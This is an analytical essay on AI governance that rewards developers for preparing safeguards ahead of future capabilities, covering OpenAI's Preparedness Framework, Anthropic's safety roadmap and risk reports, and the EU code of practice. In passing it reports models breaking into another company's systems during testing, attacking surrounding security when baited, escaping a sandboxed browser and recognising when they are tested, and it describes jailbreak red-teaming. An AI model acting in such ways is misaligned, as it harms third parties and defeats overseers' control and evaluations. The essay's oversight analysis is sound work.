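# Governance that rewards AI developers for preparing for future capabilities

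## Judging AI safety now and preparing for later

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Before releasing a model, they normally test what it can do and decide whether their safeguards are good enough. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as a filter against misuse, security against theft, or training that makes the model behave as its developer intends. This decision is a point-in-time assessment, which means it covers one model with one set of safeguards at one date.

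Most AI safety rules rest on assessments of this kind, which don't show whether a company could keep risk acceptable if a specified, more dangerous capability arrived next year. That ability is called readiness, and a company can lack it despite passing every release test so far. Governments, insurers, investors and the companies themselves could reward readiness, but only if someone can tell which companies are prepared.

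### One release decision

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, after judging the model under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the abilities the company considers dangerous and what it will do about them. The framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

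On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI worried that some answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a second test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath.

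The company then assessed the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also planted bait in very hard tasks to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Sol, running without its usual production safeguards, took the bait in 56% of tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI judged the risk of severe harm low enough to release Astra, at first limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

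That assessment is fairly thorough, but very little of it carries over to Astra's successor, because the refusal rate and the bait results are measurements of Astra. Sol went through the same process and was rated High, and one model later OpenAI needed new isolation rules, wider monitoring and a higher bar for alignment. A model may also pass only because it is weak. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that until then "our models' own limitations have given us confidence" that they were safe to deploy in the areas it tracked. On those terms, a company with no safeguards can pass as long as its models remain incapable.

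Tests can understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound because users keep finding better ways to draw them out. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities before release.

An incident that came to light the same summer illustrates the gap between the two kinds of judgement. Another unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the model could do. A release test could not have helped, because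 OpenAI was not releasing the model. OpenAI later tested the safeguards it was then using in its public products and concluded that they would have prevented the breach. If that is right, the technology existed, but OpenAI had not applied it to the model it was testing.

### Why companies prepare too little

Safeguards have a lead time because they must be developed, tested and installed. A company that wants one in place by a given date therefore has to commit resources to it well before then. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI gave an unusually concrete account of what this involved. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.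 The company wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The company bears those costs immediately, while the benefit is preventing a later harm that would fall mostly on other people. OpenAI's framework concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and no developer would bear more than part of such a loss. Suppose a $100 million safeguard would prevent a $100 billion disaster that otherwise has a 10% chance of happening. The safeguard is worth $10 billion to society. If the company would bear only 0.5% of the damage, the safeguard is worth $50 million to the company, which is less than it costs, so the company will decline to build it. The figures are invented, but they illustrate the ordinary economic problem of a benefit that its producer cannot keep.

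Companies have some private reasons to prepare. A model that breaks into another firm's computers is bad for its maker's business, and OpenAI lists its own infrastructure among the possible targets of a Critical model. But the developer's own losses would probably fall well short of the total.

Rivals make the problem worse because a developer that slows down cannot count on others doing the same. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes the safety of frontier models as a "global public good" and says that some of the company's protections would reduce risk for society only if all relevant organisations provided similar ones. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that while OpenAI was holding Astra back in August 2026, Anthropic's position was that its own most capable models needed no pause as long as the safeguards in its 186-page report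 were followed. Anthropic may well have been right about its own models, but OpenAI still had no assurance that others would match its delay.

OpenAI's framework says the company may lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but one company's neglect can still reduce what another has to prepare.

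### If-then commitments

The main response so far has been the if-then commitment, a developer's promise to stop work if a model reaches a defined level of dangerous ability before named safeguards are in place. The evaluation organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy based on it appeared that September, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). By December 2025, twelve companies had published such policies. Nine of the policies included conditions for halting release, and eight for halting development.

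A commitment of this kind has four parts, which OpenAI's rules for biology show clearly.

1. **Threshold.** The company works out how a model could contribute to a severe harm and defines the ability that would make it possible. This is a capability threshold. OpenAI's High threshold is a model that gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.
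2. **Test.** Automated evaluations come first, with scores fixed in advance that indicate a possible crossing. If the result is unclear, an internal Safety Advisory Group can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or outside testing. The group then makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides.
3. **Required safeguard.** At High, OpenAI must have protections against misuse before it releases the model, and suitable security while it is still developing it. At Critical, it needs safeguards during development whether or not it plans a release.
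4. **Consequence.** Without sufficient safeguards, a High model stays unreleased. At Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what adequate safeguards would be.

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023, which the company rewrote in 2026, organised the same parts by level. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, each with its own security and release requirements. Anthropic promised to test for the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) and every three months. If a model reached a level before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would pause. It also promised to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below. This last promise bears most directly on readiness, because Anthropic had to keep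 it before any dangerous model existed.

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, and the current version, 3.1, is dated 17 April 2026. Its main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, each defined as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause a particular severe harm. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, which mark significant risks at a lower level of ability. The framework is looser than OpenAI's about when safeguards must be in place. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, DeepMind requires measures against misuse only before external release, not for internal use or further development. DeepMind also reserves the right to wait until a model reaches a threshold before choosing specific measures, arguing that nobody can always anticipate what will suit models beyond the current frontier. That argument is fair, but choosing later leaves the company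 less to prepare in advance.

OpenAI's current framework is version 2, of 15 April 2025, which the company said in August 2026 it would revise.

### How a blocked release rewards early work

Suppose that a safeguard takes six months to build and that a company expects its models to cross the threshold in four. If the company starts now, the finished model waits two months for release. If it starts when the test comes back positive, the model waits six. Starting early gains the company four months of sales, and it keeps all of that gain whatever its rivals do. The block on release therefore gives the company a financial reason to prepare early, when most of the benefit would otherwise have gone to other people.

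OpenAI's behaviour fits this account. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold for biology, the company described how it was strengthening its safeguards and testing. In December 2025 it began planning as though each new model could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*). In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. For both biology and cybersecurity, OpenAI was working on safeguards before it needed them for a release.

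The Critical threshold is a less encouraging case. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Sixteen months later, Astra reached that level before the update had been made. The framework contained no safeguards for cybersecurity at that level and only required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified some. OpenAI wrote its stricter controls when the model already existed. It paused the activities that did not meet them but continued smaller-scale work that did, which is arguably less than the halt it had promised.

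Even so, the release came less than four weeks after the August warning. One explanation is that OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with every launch since February, so most of the work was already done. Another is that OpenAI decides for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient. Both probably contributed, but the public documents do not show how much.

The second explanation points to the main weakness of the design. The critical essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure the company must be that a safeguard works, and that the framework therefore "isn't much of a commitment". The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new lower levels but similarly finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with limited external accountability. The block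 rewards early work only to the extent that the company believes it will hold. If a company can declare weak safeguards sufficient when it crosses a threshold, it gains little by building strong ones early. The block also gives the company a reason to define thresholds generously, or to avoid looking too hard for evidence that it has crossed one.

The stage at which a rule can block a developer also matters. A rule that applies only at release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) later proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice.

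### Early-warning tests

A test that detects a capability only once it has arrived leaves no time to prepare, so developers set some tests to trigger at a lower level. Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to a Critical Capability Level. It also sets an alert threshold below that level to flag models that may reach it before the next full assessment. When a model sets off the alert, DeepMind examines how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If the model is far from the level and the risk is acceptable, DeepMind may reset the alert.

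The distance between the alert and the real threshold is a safety buffer. A model might pass the alert level the day after a test, and the developer would not find out until the next one. Building the safeguard then takes the full lead time. The buffer must therefore cover at least the progress models make during one testing interval plus the lead time. If tests run every three months and the safeguard takes six months to build, that is nine months of progress. If progress then doubles in speed, models cross the same buffer in four and a half months. Waiting for the next test could use up three of those months, leaving six weeks for six months of work. DeepMind acknowledges the problem and may test more often or move its alerts if the pace of progress makes the buffer inadequate, but it would need to forecast that pace to make the changes in time.

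OpenAI has no formal buffer of this kind, but its framework contains two substitutes. First, the company promises to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, before any official finding. Second, it uses the High threshold as a deadline for preparing for Critical, though only for AI that speeds up AI research. A model is High when it is as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. By then, according to the framework, the company needs to have made significant progress on the large investments in safety research, operations and security that Critical would require. This is the closest the framework comes to a readiness requirement, though OpenAI does not define how much progress is significant.

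Early warning also changes what a company does when the evidence is unclear. Bengio and colleagues recorded that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards after tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI followed with ChatGPT Agent in July, and Google DeepMind with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August. A year later, OpenAI used the same "cannot rule out" standard in its first announcement about Astra.

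Under that standard, doubt is enough to trigger the safeguards. A company can adopt it much more easily once its safeguards are finished, because it loses little by switching them on as a precaution. A developer without working safeguards faces a delay of unknown length, which gives it a strong incentive to argue that the evidence is inconclusive. The 2025 releases are therefore some evidence that these three companies had prepared for that particular threshold. They are weak evidence of preparation for other thresholds, since help with known biological threats was among the dangers that developers had written down first and studied longest.

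### What a rule can reward

Rules aimed at readiness differ a good deal in what they require a company to produce. Five distinct requirements come up repeatedly.

A promise takes the least effort to make. OpenAI made one when it undertook to halt at Critical, and a softer one when it said it expected to update the framework in time. Outsiders can check that a promise exists and, later, whether the company kept it, but when it is made they can learn little from it about the company's ability to keep it.

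A forecast is a dated statement about when a capability will arrive or how long a safeguard will take to build. OpenAI's underestimate of the model that attacked Hugging Face was a failed forecast, though apparently an unpublished one. Forecasts can be scored afterwards, so they are useful for judging a company's foresight. But if a rule rewards companies simply for filing forecasts, they will file many vague ones.

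Inspectors can examine completed safety work now, such as OpenAI's monitoring of every training run and evaluation in which its more capable models use tools. But a finished safeguard may be better suited to past dangers than to future ones.

A rehearsal tests whether a developer's preparations work together under pressure. In November 2026 OpenAI announced an exercise in which researchers from the security firm Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to attack its own defences. As described, the attackers would have only today's models. To rehearse for a future capability, the organisers would also have to give them something a later model might obtain unaided, such as stolen passwords or access to the internal network.

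Money set aside can pay for safeguards or compensate victims. It is the easiest of the five to count, and it deals directly with the problem that preparation costs money now. Developers can reserve computing power in the same way. A developer that suddenly has to spend a fifth more on monitoring its models will find this easier if it has budgeted for it. But a reserve does not shorten the time needed to develop a safeguard that nobody yet knows how to build.

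## Anthropic's published safety goals and its record in meeting them

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped much of its if-then commitment, the first published by any company. It now keeps a public list of dated safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and reports its own progress on them. A company that prepares too late under an if-then commitment faces a blocked release, but the main penalty for missing a Roadmap goal is embarrassment. Anthropic's first nine months under the new arrangement give some evidence of how well the risk of embarrassment motivates a company to prepare on time.

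### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic described its old policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. This looked like a promise to pause, but a footnote allowed an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, traces that exception through successive versions of the policy. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From the second version onwards, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

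Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was pressure from rivals, which it called a collective action problem. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

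Another reason for the rewrite was the difficulty of meeting the old policy's higher safety levels, which implied protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft by state-backed hackers. Holden Karnofsky, the Anthropic adviser who led the rewrite, thought the company might need such protection within about two years. He saw no plausible way to have it by then except by pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar.

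Blocking a release until a safeguard is ready works less well when the safeguard takes many years to build. Suppose a safeguard takes five years and the threshold that requires it is two years away. A company that starts today would still have to wait three years after reaching the threshold, and its rivals would probably overtake it in that time. It may then find it easier to change the rule than to obey it. Karnofsky observed something like this inside Anthropic. Staff had worked urgently on the current level of safeguards but not on the next, where they could either try long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

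The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. A decision about Claude Opus 4.6 shows how much room there was for this incentive to influence the outcome. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that the model had not crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. If it had decided otherwise, it would have had to publish a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one.

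There is no evidence that the incentive influenced the decision, and Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. But outsiders have little reason to be confident in a judgement this close when one answer is far more burdensome for the company than the other.

### What Anthropic dropped and what it added

The rewrite removed the implied commitment to pause and the escalating safety levels, which had set out safeguards for two levels beyond current capabilities. Anthropic now considers fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid and prefers to describe the safety argument a developer should be able to make. In March 2025, Anthropic had already dropped its promise to define each level's tests in advance.

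Anthropic did not weaken its existing safeguards. These include controls against the theft of model weights, and smaller models, called classifiers, that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons.

The current text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and was still listed as the latest version when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. The policy covers four dangers: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

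Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plan differ most for automated research. It recommends that developers at this threshold have security roughly at RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop state-level attackers from stealing model weights. It also recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from misusing a model. Its own plan is more modest. It consists of exploratory security projects, close monitoring of internal work, systematic tests of alignment, better attacks on its own safeguards, and public reports on all of these. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

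Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold and no competitor is close. It would then wait until it could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. The second is when all competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. Both promises require good information about competitors' unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack that information.

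Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November the company paused the general release of new frontier models.

The most substantial addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It assesses the overall danger from the company's models and explains whether the benefits justify that danger. The misalignment argument in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities and that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. The reports also cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports, and must include any such model that Anthropic uses for large-scale autonomous research. This partly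 addresses the problem in the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model. However, after deciding that an internal model is significantly riskier, Anthropic has 30 days to publish its analysis and can keep using the model in the meantime.

### How the Roadmap is meant to work

Anthropic calls the Roadmap a "forcing function", meaning something that makes people do work they would otherwise put off. Many safety measures need several departments to cooperate, and most of the staff involved have other priorities. Karnofsky's example is making models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. Researchers had to build classifiers, engineers had to run them cheaply in live products, and other staff had to handle customers' complaints, decide on exemptions and make sure that partner companies applied the same rules. When the goal is public, everyone involved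 has the same understanding of whether this work comes first.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) gives each current goal a target date, except in alignment, where none remains. The company keeps a log of changes and an archive of the original wording, so readers can compare what it promised with what it later counted as success. For several goals, it stated in advance whether its confidence in succeeding was high or moderate. Anthropic itself judges whether it has met its goals, and it must discuss changed or missed goals in its Risk Reports.

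The goals are explicitly not hard commitments. Anthropic says it will try to avoid making them less ambitious "because we simply can't execute", but it reserves the right to change them as its understanding improves. Outsiders will often struggle to tell which of these reasons is behind a change. All full-time staff are better placed to tell because they receive the unredacted version, as do the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors.

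### The record so far

The table combines the Roadmap's log with the archive in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026). The results are Anthropic's own judgements as of 19 October 2026.

| Goal | First target date | Changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | None | Complete by 2 April, with two projects chosen |
| Secure research environment: list the parts needed and estimate costs and timelines | 15 May 2026 | Moved on 5 May to 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
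| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Renamed "inference verification" | Met |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | None | Finished 29 March; no successor goal |
| Policy proposals for managing risk across the industry | 1 July 2026 | None | Declared met on 8 July; two new policy goals in October |
| Internal red-teaming that outperforms the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | None | Met on 6 October 2026 |
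| Training and alignment tests in line with Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | One requirement reworded on 10 July | Partly met; retired on 19 October |
| General strengthening of security | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added in October | Open |
| Fully automated investigation of attacks | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
| Central records and AI monitoring of internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | None | Open |
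| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | New in October | Open |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | New in October | Open |

Anthropic postponed the secure research environment ten days before its deadline. It said it had moved the resources to general security work, which it expected to improve safety more. It had also begun to doubt that networks isolated from the outside world would be feasible within one to two years.

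That is a respectable reason to change a plan. By October Anthropic had built prototype environments to measure how much extreme security would slow its researchers, looked into the systems that would take longest to change, and begun using some of the controls. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. This preparation is useful because a company needs to know how long a safeguard takes to build in order to know when to start. But the original plan also included equally strong physical security, and Anthropic put most of its effort elsewhere. In October it added the physical security of data centres to its general security goal, which is not due until July 2027.

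The verification prototype, which was always due in September, is the clearest new defence to come from the finished goals. It checks that an output came from a particular set of model weights, which would help expose an attacker who had secretly altered or replaced a model. While building it, Anthropic began digitally signing all of its internal model traffic and caught one rare, harmless fault.

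The data-retention goal had a much weaker result. Anthropic promises some customers that it will not keep their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. It committed to writing an internal report on the problem and then, within six weeks, either setting a new goal or announcing that it would not. It finished the report three days early and chose not to set a new goal. This met the commitment but left the public without its only dated measure of the work. The company says that a major project on retention is under way for certain future models and that other internal processes will keep it moving.

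The red-teaming goal was more demanding. Red-teaming means attacking your own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Anthropic already ran a bug bounty that paid outsiders for successful jailbreaks, and it wanted an internal method that would find more jailbreaks than all the participants combined. It compared an automated system with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September 2026, using eight questions on each of three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties took weeks or months. Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence in reaching this goal, and reached it almost three months early.

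Anthropic did worst on its alignment goal, which concerned Claude's Constitution, the public document describing how it wants its models to behave. The company kept the document up to date, included it in its alignment tests and used interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) in those tests. It had also planned to check its arguments thoroughly by testing whether its methods could catch deliberately misaligned models, but admitted that it did this less extensively than intended. The goal also included a regular review of training data for conflicts with the Constitution. Anthropic stopped running this review routinely because it found nothing that existing checks had missed. That could mean the data were clean, or that the review was not sensitive enough to find subtler problems.

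Anthropic had already reworded part of this goal in July. It had first committed to updating the public Constitution within 90 days of a relevant internal update. Under the new wording, the 90 days began when it deployed a model trained on the new version. The company called this a clarification, but the change probably gives it more time.

Since October, the Roadmap has contained no dated goal for alignment, one of its four main areas. Anthropic says it is considering which goals would work best. Retiring a partly missed goal before finding a replacement fits poorly with the company's aim of not lowering its ambitions when it falls short, though it may be right that the old goal was badly designed.

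Anthropic has completed most of the goals that have come due, and its confidence statements look reasonable. It completed both goals in which it had high confidence on time or within about a day. Results were more varied for the goals in which it had only moderate confidence. There are too few goals to test its forecasting properly, and words such as "moderate" are too vague to score.

### Completed goals and the level of risk

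Most of the goals Anthropic finished were to write a report, choose projects, propose a policy or build a prototype. A company can do all of this while the danger from its models grows. Over the first six months of the Roadmap, Anthropic itself came to assess risk as slightly higher. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers and revised its past assessment of known chemical and biological threats for the worse.

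Neither change means that the Roadmap failed, because models became more capable and a company that looks harder will find more problems. But the classifier gap is a reason for caution about the red-teaming result. An automated attacker that beats human ones shows that Anthropic can find weaknesses quickly. To show that risk is lower, Anthropic would need to show that weaknesses were becoming rarer or harder to exploit from one generation of classifiers to the next. It tested three generations, so it may well have the data, but its published summary only compares the automated attacker with the human ones.

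The policy's thresholds don't cover some dangers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), found it odd that Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its main threats. A few weeks later, OpenAI judged Astra to be Critical in that area.

Anthropic also has to meet its goals before the capability arrives. It considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams "as soon as early 2027". It expects to have completed most of its goals by then, including those for attack investigations and internal monitoring. But the target date for strengthening security generally, probably its broadest goal, is July 2027. If the systems do arrive in early 2027, Anthropic will have them months before it is due to finish that work.

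The policy sets the threshold for automated research at the point where either Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling the speed means making two years of normal progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in that time.

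In August, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026), though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

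On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on an expected doubling as well as an observed one. Zinner points out that benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof will decide too late.

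This is some evidence for the argument that the old policy discouraged such declarations. Anthropic declared a very high threshold met before any released model had clearly reached it, and doing so would have harmed the company far more if the declaration had obliged it to pause. Other pressures could also explain the decision. Companies have legal reasons to disclose risks to investors, and METR had published its doubts five days earlier. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or when it expects them.

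### Karnofsky's defence and the critics

Williams and Freund were initially rather negative about the rewrite. They worried mainly that it made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, whereas a Risk Report in which Anthropic admits to high risk and justifies going ahead is unlikely to provoke the same reaction. They objected less strongly than some critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

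Karnofsky replies that making one company stop alone was never a central aim of these policies. He thinks they can work without being absolute, since a company will work fairly hard to meet a standard it has publicly set itself. He also thinks rigid promises can do harm, because if a company guesses wrongly about the future, its staff may end up satisfying the letter of an outdated rule instead of doing more useful safety work. In his view, the old policy may have led Anthropic to concentrate on the theft of model weights and neglect routine security improvements that guard against many kinds of attack. The decision in May to move resources to general security is consistent with this view.

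His best evidence for the forcing function is Anthropic's resistance to jailbreaks, which he believes it would not have achieved without something like the policy. But Anthropic did that work under the old version, when it had also promised not to release models without the safeguards, so the episode can't show whether a public goal alone would have been enough. The Roadmap is a better test. So far it has worked for modest projects and one difficult research goal, but the most disruptive goals are still open.

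Karnofsky and his critics partly agree about trust. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. He objects mainly to the idea that any loosening of a safety policy is dishonourable, because that idea discourages companies from admitting mistakes. Williams and Freund largely accept Anthropic's reasons. They would rather the company were honest about its limits than retain a promise it would not follow in practice, or use the escape clause and then have to argue that its contribution to the risk was small.

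Still, outsiders can plan around a promise only if they expect it to last, and Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Most of the changes were minor, and some strengthened oversight. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could make more promises that don't depend on its rivals, such as minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals. This seems a good idea because it would leave the company free to change its methods but make it harder to understaff or underfund a goal and later report that priorities had changed.

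### External review and board approval

Williams and Freund's other main complaint is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The policy provides some checks, but most don't prevent the company from going ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Trust. The board and the Trust must give explicit approval only when Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models. An extra check makes sense there because a company can use this argument to justify almost anything its rivals are already doing.

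A Risk Report must undergo external review if it covers a model past the automated research threshold and has significant redactions. The Trust has also been able to request a review since April 2026, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not done so for the August report. Anthropic must also commission an outside check of its compliance about once a year, which covers its procedures but not whether risk is low.

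The voluntary reviews so far have been more useful than these narrow requirements suggest. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the first Risk Report's section on automated research, and expected Anthropic to update the public version with changes that METR's revised review had anticipated. The November review revealed a disagreement about the threshold that readers could not have identified from the public report.

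Reviewers' access and independence vary a good deal, however. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but it made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw much more evidence, but Anthropic removed most of what they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers largely have to take them on trust.

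It is unclear whether the November declaration triggers the compulsory review, because the policy requires the review for a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic based its declaration on future models. Anthropic says it is evaluating the implications. If it applies the requirement to its next Risk Report, it will have to show every section, with almost no redactions, to at least one outside reviewer, who will be free to publish criticism but not confidential details.

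None of these reviews is an audit of the Roadmap itself. A reviewer could check without much difficulty whether the red-teaming comparison was fair, or whether the resources Anthropic moved in May went to general security.

Anthropic hopes other developers will publish similar goals, but none appears to have produced a comparable roadmap. Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed, including decisions about internal models, in the structured way that Risk Reports require. They worried that rivals would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency.

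## Laws and agreements that require forecasts and plans: the EU, California and the White House

Anthropic published its safety goals voluntarily, and no other developer appears to have done the same. Governments can press every large developer to plan ahead, and the European Union, California and the White House have each tried this in some form. The EU goes furthest, because only its rules have developers estimate when their models will reach the next level of danger.

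### The legal standing of the EU code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models are advanced enough to pose systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it doesn't specify how. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts set out the details in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025.

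No company has to sign the code. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than other methods. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that does not sign must show compliance by other means. Since Article 55 doesn't mention capability forecasts, such a company could probably comply without making one. Signing doesn't fully protect a company, because the code states that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

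The Act's duties for these models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It enforces them through its AI Office, which can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

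### Duties about future models

Under the code, a company divides each major risk into systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels defined mainly by what a model can do. The company uses these tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable. For each risk, at least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities, so the company always has a next level to prepare for.

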